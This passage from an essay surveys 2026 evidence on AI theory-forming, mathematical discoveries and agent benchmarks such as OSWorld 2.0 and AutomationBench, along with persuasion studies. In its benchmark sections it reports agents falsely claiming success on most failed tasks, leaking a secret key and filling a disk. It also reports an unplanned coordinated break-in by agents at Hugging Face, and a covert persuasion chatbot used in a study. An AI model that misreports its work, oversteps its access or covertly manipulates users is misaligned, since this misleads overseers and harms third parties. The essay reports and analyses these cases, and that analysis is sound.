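When a real research question has no known answer yet, there is no answer to hide from a model. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, therefore generated theories from papers available up to June 2025 and checked them against papers from the following six months.

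Their system, Theorizer, starts from an AI research question. It finds up to 100 relevant papers, extracts the results that bear on the question and has a language model, GPT-4.1, combine them into a theory. Each theory consists of one or more laws, such as "A increases B", with the conditions under which they should hold and the evidence for them. Jansen and colleagues generated 2,856 theories using 13,744 papers. Some came from the full system and others from the language model alone, without the papers. They asked for accurate theories in half of the experimental conditions and novel ones in the other half.

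To check a law, a language model listed what experiments should find if the law was true, and the system searched later papers for such experiments. The evidence came from a pool of 4,554 papers.

| Aim and source of the laws | Laws with any relevant evidence | Share of evidence in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from memory | 45% | 88% |
| Accuracy, from papers | 51% | 90% |
| Novelty, from memory | 4% | 34% |
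| Novelty, from papers | 16% | 61% |

Reading papers barely helped when the system aimed for accuracy, perhaps because the model already knew the field's safe generalisations. It helped much more with novel laws, where the share of evidence supporting them rose from 34 to 61 per cent. But hardly any later papers had tested the novel laws, so the 61 per cent comes from only 121 of 790 laws. Six months of papers is not enough to tell whether the rest are wrong, uninteresting or ahead of their time.

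Even 90 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because papers in AI usually report that a method worked. Published results will therefore tend to support a law that predicts an improvement, whether or not the law identifies the reason. Asking for novelty also seemed to increase it only slightly. A language-model judge rated the novelty of the accuracy-focused laws at 5.8 out of 10, and of the novelty-focused ones at 6.1 to 6.3.

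These laws are modest theories on the predictive account, because they generalise from past results to future ones. But a law like "A increases B" lacks most of what Deutsch's account requires of a theory, since it doesn't explain why A increases B. Jansen and colleagues count a plausible mechanism among the qualities of a good theory, but their check against later papers tests only the predictions. GPT-4.1 is also far behind the models of late 2026, so the study is better evidence that grounding theories in published results helps than it is of the limits of present systems.

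### Working out the rules of unfamiliar games

None of the language models in these tests could try something and see what happened. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires agents to do this. It consists of small games on a coloured grid, with no instructions. The agent has to discover what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win, and later levels add complications. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so it can't do well by trying everything. When the benchmark came out, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent.

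Playing such a game involves forming theories on a small scale. Suppose a red door stays shut when the agent reaches it with a blue key, although an earlier door opened. The agent might guess that the key has to match the door's colour. This guess is an abduction, and it implies that a red key would open the red door. The agent can test this in a few moves and discard the guess if the door stays shut.

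GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the harness that the benchmark's organisers use for every model, and 99.9 per cent in a harness that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Without that reasoning, a model may have a record of its moves but not of the reasons for them. In the example, the record would show that it had walked away from the red door, but not its guess about colours. It would have to work out the guess again or, worse, might form a different one and repeat experiments it had already done. Each repetition uses up actions and lowers the score.

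The games and the model were the same in both cases, and keeping the model's own reasoning adds no information about the rules. The 37-point gap therefore comes mostly from losing theories that the model was able to form. The lower score is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but the higher one is fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players remember their reasoning between moves. The definition of AGI also applies to a whole system, which includes its memory.

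The result rules out the claim that present systems can only repeat theories they have read. It contrasts sharply with the results from Zhang's invented worlds, and three differences may explain why. GPT-6 Astra is newer than any model Zhang tested. It could experiment, so a wrong guess soon led to a visible failure. A game about coloured keys also has no textbook rules that could interfere with the new ones, as ordinary mechanics did in Decay World.

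The test scores systems relative to human players, so 99.9 per cent shows that the system is about as efficient as the players in the comparison, not how far it might surpass them. Developers may also have trained the model on many games of a similar style. Most importantly, the designers chose rules that an ordinary person could discover in a short session, in a small world that responds immediately and consistently. Working out such rules takes about as much theorising as finding out why a car won't start. General relativity, by contrast, took years of work on a question that most physicists weren't asking, with very little data to test the answer.

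## What do AI's discoveries in mathematics and science show?

AI systems have done far more than work out the rules of small games. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) counts about three famous open mathematical problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 reported solved in 2026, all with AI.

How much theory-forming a discovery involves depends on what the discoverer had to supply. Someone may solve a problem that others posed, using either known ideas or a concept that nobody had before. More rarely, someone chooses a question that others weren't asking, or builds a framework in which new questions make sense, as Einstein did. A correct answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

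### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, a point five steps away is at distance 1, and so is a point three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point far from the edge then has 12 partners at distance 1, so the grid gives almost 6*n* pairs. Finer grids allow more partners per point, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better than this, meaning that the number of partners per point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*.

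OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. According to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*, researchers gave the model the conjecture and left it to work alone. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter version of the proof, with comments from each of the nine mathematicians involved.

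The proof generalises Erdős's grid. Mathematicians can treat the point *a* steps across and *b* steps up as the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. The prime 5 then splits into two factors, (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length 1, so a point can have a partner at distance 1 in that direction. Erdős obtained more directions by using more primes, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, in which each prime splits into more factors.

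If a prime splits into *f* pairs of factors, there are 2^*f* ways to choose one factor from each pair. Only some of these choices give usable directions, but in suitable number systems the number of usable directions still grows exponentially with *f*. The proof projects a grid of points from 2*f* dimensions onto the plane, and the number of points also grows exponentially with *f*. The number of partners per point is therefore at least a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős had thought impossible. The exponent is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the shortened proof, but it doesn't shrink as the number of points grows.

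Most of the ideas were already in the literature. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to build the number systems, and the method for finding the directions resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh used on a different problem. The new step was to let the size of the number system grow without limit. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that mathematicians had little reason to try this because the construction does no better than Erdős's grid in any fixed number system. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and considered increasing the size, but found such constructions hard to control.

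### How new was the idea?

Tim Gowers, another of the nine, proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. The difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time the experts then need. The first term is 2^*k* because experts without the hints could try every possibility, such as all 1,024 for a 10-bit hint. The measure resembles the predictive account of theories because it counts only the information that a proof adds to what experts already know.

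Gowers suggests three hints for experts seeking the unit distance proof: to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. The first hint is nominally one bit, but it was worth more because almost everybody believed the conjecture. Gowers still thinks the hints are fairly short in total, and guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would have needed many more.

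Among other experts, Arul Shankar concludes that current models can have original, ingenious ideas, and Mullainathan called the disproof a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, points out that the disproof brought no powerful new geometric tools. These judgements are compatible, because the idea can be new to the problem without giving geometers much to use elsewhere.

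Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts similar to those who studied the model's proof would have found a counterexample in about the same time if somebody had brought them together to look for one. That may be right, but they would have started with Gowers's most surprising hint. The model combined everything that Bloom says a person would have needed to find the proof alone, including a serious interest in disproving the conjecture, faith in other number systems and a good knowledge of the relevant theory.

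### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. For example, one such map turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*), and subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first undoes it. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it equals 1 everywhere. Keller conjectured that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomials can undo the map.

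The Indian Express' *When machines do math* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

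Three cubic polynomials in three variables have 60 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3⁶⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10²⁸. Something must have guided the search towards promising formulas, and that guidance may have amounted to a small theory of where counterexamples could be. The formulas settle Keller's question, but they don't contain that theory, and anyone who wants to know why the conjecture fails has to work out the reason from the example.

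### Yang–Mills theory and its human foundations

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it successfully for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that it is well defined. The result solves half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The other half, whether the theory has a "mass gap" (a minimum mass for its particles), was still open in late November.

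A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also says that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier human work that the proof rests on. Wood made a similar complaint about the unit distance proof. Missing credit is unfair, and it makes it hard to judge how much of the thinking was new, because readers can mistake borrowed ideas for original ones.

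People had also already devised the physical theory, compared it with experiments and decided that its existence was worth proving. The equivalent in astronomy would be proving that Newton's equations always have a solution, which is a different achievement from coming up with universal gravitation.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The ordinary method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, or square tables of numbers, takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on blocks within larger matrices, so each doubling of *n* multiplies the work by seven. This lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Over the following decades, researchers lowered it to about 2.37, and many expected its lower limit to be 2.

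In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Andreas Maier reports that OpenAI published a method in October for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in roughly *n*^(9/4) steps, and then, on 24 November, a proof that no method has a lower exponent. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the new method takes a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method.

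The proof that no faster method exists is harder to attribute to a lucky search than the method itself. A system could find a fast method by trying many, but the lower bound has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Gowers drew a similar distinction between proofs and counterexamples in May. After misunderstanding a call about the unit distance result, Gowers spent an evening believing that AI had proved the conjecture and that mathematicians might soon be obsolete. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, which a computer might reach without deep insight. A proof about all possible algorithms is less reassuring, although a system can also find proofs by trying many arguments and discarding those that fail.

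### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

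Unlike OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, this proof depended on an expert. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work in which Alpöge chose the directions and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. At least one key choice came from Claude. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the chain's length.

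In March, Tao said that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, as quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who built an automatic map of the proof's subject matter, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. It is quite possible that it makes a new connection. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

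Nobody can say yet, because nobody, including Alpöge, understands the whole proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that still takes 13 intermediate statements on trust from the Lean code. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* (The New Indian Express) quotes Tao as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work. Many mathematicians would count that as a serious shortcoming. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) takes up William Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems alone.

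Still, a proof that people can't follow may contain good ideas, and its length is a poor guide to whether it does. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has already cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. If the proof keeps shrinking until a few ideas account for most of it, those ideas will be much better evidence of theory-forming than the certificate is.

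In an earlier attempt, in August, Claude came closer to changing the question. It failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a different result about the zeta function, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product of the request. Scientific American described the result as AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes. Claude's instructions hadn't directed it to this problem, though mathematicians already regarded the problem as unresolved.

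The Navier–Stokes problem, also on the Millennium list, is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down by producing infinite values. OpenAI published a solution in September showing that they can. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with Claude, proved the stronger result that this can happen without any outside force on the fluid.

### Hypotheses and searches in empirical science

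Outside mathematics, a hypothesis has to agree with experimental results. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that propose hypotheses, test them and revise them in light of the results. King's robot Adam, a narrow system, did this years ago. It represented rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish them, carried out the experiments and updated the hypotheses' probabilities. It could express hypotheses only in concepts its designers had supplied.

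Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a new law in theoretical physics proposed by a language model. GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for certain interactions of gluons, the carriers of the strong force, and another OpenAI model proved it. Physicists had long assumed that these interactions had zero probability at the simplest level of calculation, but the formula shows that the probability isn't zero in one special arrangement of the particles. This is closer to Kepler's work than to Newton's, since it adds a law within an existing framework.

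The best-known biological case involves much more search. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. That is almost 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years for one full-time researcher. Proposing that some stretches of DNA encode an unknown enzyme system counts as forming a hypothesis, but a modest one until somebody knows what the system does, and as of early October nobody did.

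It is also unclear how much people contributed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see those conversations.

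If the team's work influenced the result, the discovery has the same weakness as a result from a historical model with modern text in its training data. If Anthropic's staff steered the agents towards the right part of the databases, people supplied a large part of the hypothesis. In either case the agents did the searching, and the dispute is about who knew what to look for.

The division of labour is clearer in OpenAI's protein design work. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how general-purpose models used reasoning and code to design proteins intended to bind to given targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News.

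Each design is a testable prediction about one molecule, and an 11 per cent success rate is good enough for practical work. If designs succeed independently at that rate, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A theory of protein binding that failed 89 per cent of the time would be poor. The models evidently encode enough information about binding to do far better than chance, but the experiment produced new molecules and no new general account of why proteins bind.

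### Epoch AI's own research tasks

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks its own staff do, which no proof checker or binding test could settle. No model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

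These are weaknesses in judging ideas, which matters as much to forming theories as having ideas does. A mathematical agent can succeed despite poor judgement if Lean rejects its mistakes, but no comparable check rejects a report that is accurate and misses the point. King also observes that human scientists remain better at identifying important questions rather than merely tractable ones. According to Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind sees a similar limit in AI research agents. They can improve on the best existing result, but they don't reliably make conceptual leaps, and they level off where human researchers keep improving.

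Epoch's test suggests that success on famous problems doesn't guarantee that AI can interpret a set of results, although two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The test covers only one organisation's tasks, and Epoch's staff graded the answers against their own expectations, so it can't show how models would compare with researchers in general.

### Does training data limit discovery?

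Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that a limit on how often a model makes discoveries can be calculated from a simple count of its training data. They start from a standard way to estimate what a sample has missed. If 50 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. Similarly, the monofact rate, which is the share of training documents whose fact occurs only once in the data, estimates the chance that the next true statement is one the model has never seen.

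Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already used this rate to show that a well-calibrated model must sometimes produce falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of plausible new statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. If μ is the monofact rate, and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier, then the chance that a statement is a discovery is, apart from error terms,

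at least α(1 − ρ)μ and at most βμ.

If μ is 0.2, α is 0.1, and β and ρ are both 0.5, between 1 and 10 per cent of the model's statements should be discoveries. The model also produces one frontier falsehood per discovery if frontier statements have a 50 per cent chance of being true, and nine if the chance is 10 per cent.

In experiments, models trained on data with higher monofact rates (the share of facts that appear only once) recovered more of the answers to problems in materials science and genomics, all of which dated from after the models' original training. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

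The theorem relies on strong assumptions: each document contains one statement, every statement in the training data is true, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The upper limit also rises with the model's calibration error, so it constrains a badly calibrated model very little.

Even if the assumptions hold, the limit applies to single statements that a model produces unprompted. An agent can generate a thousand candidates and keep those that pass a test. At a 1 per cent success rate, about ten should succeed, though some might be duplicates. More attempts would yield more successes, so the theorem limits how efficiently a model guesses but not how much it can eventually discover. It also treats the set of possible statements as fixed, so it doesn't cover the invention of concepts that make it possible to state things nobody could state before.

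### Evidence for and against theory-forming

The best evidence that these systems form theories is how the unit distance model reached its proof. Shankar read its written reasoning and found that the model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, mostly in search of a counterexample. It then wrote a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that", and after that it worked out the proof quite methodically. This is close to Popper's picture of conjecture followed by criticism. A theory also does not have to change the framework of a field. Le Verrier's explanation of Uranus's orbit was a theory, although it relied on Newton's laws and answered a question that other astronomers were already asking.

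The case against starts with the fact that people chose the problems. Erdős, Keller, Riemann and the physicists selected them, often after decades in which mathematicians learned which ones mattered. Shalyt and colleagues regard posing the right question as the critical skill that AI lacks. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. The public sees the successes, but Wood warns that it doesn't see how often models have claimed proofs that were wrong. People also helped clarify the idea behind the unit distance proof. The model's argument used many primes, and Sawin realised after reading it that one was enough.

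The objection about questions is stronger than the one about originality. When given a problem, the best systems now find ideas that leading experts missed, and it would be odd to deny that they form theories on that scale. But none of these cases shows a system choosing a question that changed what a field was trying to explain. A possible exception is a candidate theory of quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted on 25 November, after developing it with GPT-6 Astra over months. If it succeeds, it could be a new framework like general relativity, though physicists have been asking for such a theory for a century, and Chandrasekaran worked on it with the model throughout.

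## How well do present systems act on the world?

Present AI systems act on the world much better in some ways than in others. They change people's minds in text conversations more than champion debaters do, but they finish only about half of the long office tasks that researchers set them. Their performance in business and the physical world is harder to judge because trials are slow and people often do part of the work.

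### Software

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, presents a benchmark that tests whether agents can use a computer as an office worker does. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim by following a guide to an old claims website, matching receipts in an inbox to charges in a bank account, and finding the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the agent should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

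The benchmark's software then checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The full-completion score counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports a partial score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, covering only the tasks that work without internet access.

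Agents complete whole tasks much less often. In November 2026 the highest figure on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard was 44.3 per cent, for Claude Opus 5, up from 20.6 per cent for the best agent in June. Its partial score in the same run was 77.7 per cent. If Opus 5 had that chance of passing each checkpoint independently, it would have completed about one task in 1,000, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. On the tasks it didn't complete, it earned about 60 per cent of the credit. That credit may have little practical value. An accounts department, for example, will return a claim that has the right receipts but the wrong account code.

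Small differences between published scores don't mean much. Another run of Opus 5 at the same effort setting completed only 31.4 per cent of tasks. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, points out that the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 differ in their tasks and grading, and that companies test on different subsets.

Two people completed each task to check that it was possible, so humans can reach 100 per cent, although an ordinary office worker might not do so at the first attempt. Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, which is faster than a person. Agents can cost more than people, however. The best one in June cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per completed task. A person who could reliably do a typical task in 1.6 hours would have cost less at any rate below $220 an hour.

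XLANG Lab's analysis of the June agents helps explain why they often fell short. They handled individual clicks and commands well, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort repairing their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than about two and three-quarter hours.

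The agents did worst when they had to work out facts that the instructions didn't state and keep them up to date. This is partly a small-scale failure to form theories. An agent that assumes nothing has changed since it last read the inbox has a false theory of its own situation, and every later step depends on that theory.

Some agents also did damage while pursuing their goals. One published a project's code, including a secret key. Another found that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

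AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, tests agents that send requests directly to business applications instead of working through a screen. Each task sets up a small simulated company. The agent receives one instruction, can't ask questions, and has to discover which of about 500 types of request it needs. Shepard and Salimans (2026) give no partial credit, reasoning that businesses don't want half-finished work.

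A sample task in Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* illustrates the difficulty. The agent has to record that a deal with Meridian Corp has closed and notify the right team. The customer database lists three companies with nearly identical names. The deal is worth €120,000, and a spreadsheet gives two exchange rates, so an agent that uses the outdated one will report $132,000 instead of $156,000. The rules about whom to notify are in an email that the prompt doesn't mention. They require a second message if the customer has a serious unresolved complaint, which in this case is listed under its parent company. The agent fails if it messages the wrong team, so it can't just notify everyone.

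In April 2026 the best model completed 9.9 per cent of these tasks. Astra reached 41.4 per cent at its launch in September, and in November *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Koray Kavukcuoglu, 2026) reported 56.3 per cent for that Google model. Results vary by type of work. Neon completes 68 per cent of the marketing tasks, while the best score in human resources is GPT-6.2 Astra's 43 per cent.

These scores probably understate how well agents do ordinary office work, because Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models found them easy. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97 per cent. To check that the hard tasks were possible, Shepard and Salimans gave models hints about which requests to use, and small models then scored around 80 to 100 per cent. This check doesn't measure how many tasks a human employee would complete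 without hints, so AutomationBench can't show whether agents surpass people.

Some of the failures come from breaking rules. In a separate, more lenient test, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, Neon met 94 per cent of the individual objectives but scored 79.3 per cent when rule violations counted against it.

False reports of success may be a bigger problem for employers. When the leading models failed in April, they usually reported success. Claude Opus did so in 72 per cent of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84 per cent and Gemini in 91 per cent. An employer can plan around reported failures, but if an assistant reports success either way, somebody has to check all of its work.

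Agents can also be effective at things nobody asked them to do. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents carried out an unplanned, coordinated break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models the following month.

### People

The comparison with humans is much better for persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and several groups of people try to change the views of volunteers in Britain. Volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change among volunteers who had chatted about something unrelated.

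| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, their results were about one point better, which could be chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

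The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

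Whether this makes AI better than people at persuasion again depends on whether speed counts. It should count under a definition based on getting results, since a campaign's success depends on how many minds it changes. But the result gives little reason to think the AI understood its listeners better than the debaters did.

It is also unclear how much the volunteers were weighing reasons. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The volunteers seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so they were in a poor position to reject bad reasons.

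People can change their opinions without acting on them, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations. Each volunteer could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

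The donation test left out much of a canvasser's job. Professional canvassers have to get a stranger's attention before they can persuade them, usually in person. The firm's 22,583 donors, who had given £824,297 in total (about £36.50 each), had not signed up for a study and could walk away.

Most of the change in opinion also faded. Among volunteers who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

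A field experiment suggests that chatbots influence people much less when they haven't agreed to a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by the equivalent of 21 points.

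The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, while the open one had the user's attention for a whole conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, although every political campaign has access to it. This lack of evidence fits the field experiment but isn't conclusive, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect. AI systems surpass expert humans at persuading a stranger who is already reading their messages, which is a smaller achievement than surpassing those experts at influencing a society.

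### Organisations

Running a business combines many small tasks with decisions whose effects appear weeks later. Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, simulates this by giving a model $500 and a vending-machine business to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates, orders stock and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. Kavukcuoglu reports that Gemini 4 Neon turned the $500 into $16,843. Andon Labs estimated in 2025 that a good strategy would make about $63,000, a figure it calculated without testing human players.

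In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15.

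The shop did better later that year, with newer models and better tools, and it rarely had a losing week. Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to procedures, such as making the model check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. But when the Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom, journalists persuaded the model to give its stock away, and it lost hundreds of dollars. The models in these trials are much weaker than those of late 2026, but the trials still show which mistakes a benchmark can miss, since many of the journalists' arguments had not come up in tests with simulated customers.

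A shopkeeper with ordinary common sense would have avoided most of these losses. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to either side, since Claude couldn't see its shop or customers, and a shopkeeper would also have had to do the physical work.

### The physical world

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a physical test that most adults would pass. A machine has to enter an unfamiliar American home and make a cup of coffee, which means finding the coffee, a mug and the coffee maker, and working out how to use the coffee maker. In January 2024 the robotics company Figure showed a humanoid robot making coffee after ten hours of training. The robot put a pod into a particular machine and pressed a button. It didn't have to search a kitchen or figure out an unfamiliar appliance, which are the parts of Wozniak's test that require generality.

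Another company, Physical Intelligence, came closer to those parts in April 2025. It took two-armed robots on wheels into homes that were not in their training data and told them to do chores such as putting dishes in the sink or clothes in a laundry basket. The company had trained the model on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 other homes, along with data from other robots and from the web. In the new homes, the model did about as well as a version trained on data from those same homes. That is good evidence of generalisation, but both versions made mistakes. In some kitchens the robot could not open drawers with unfamiliar handles, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

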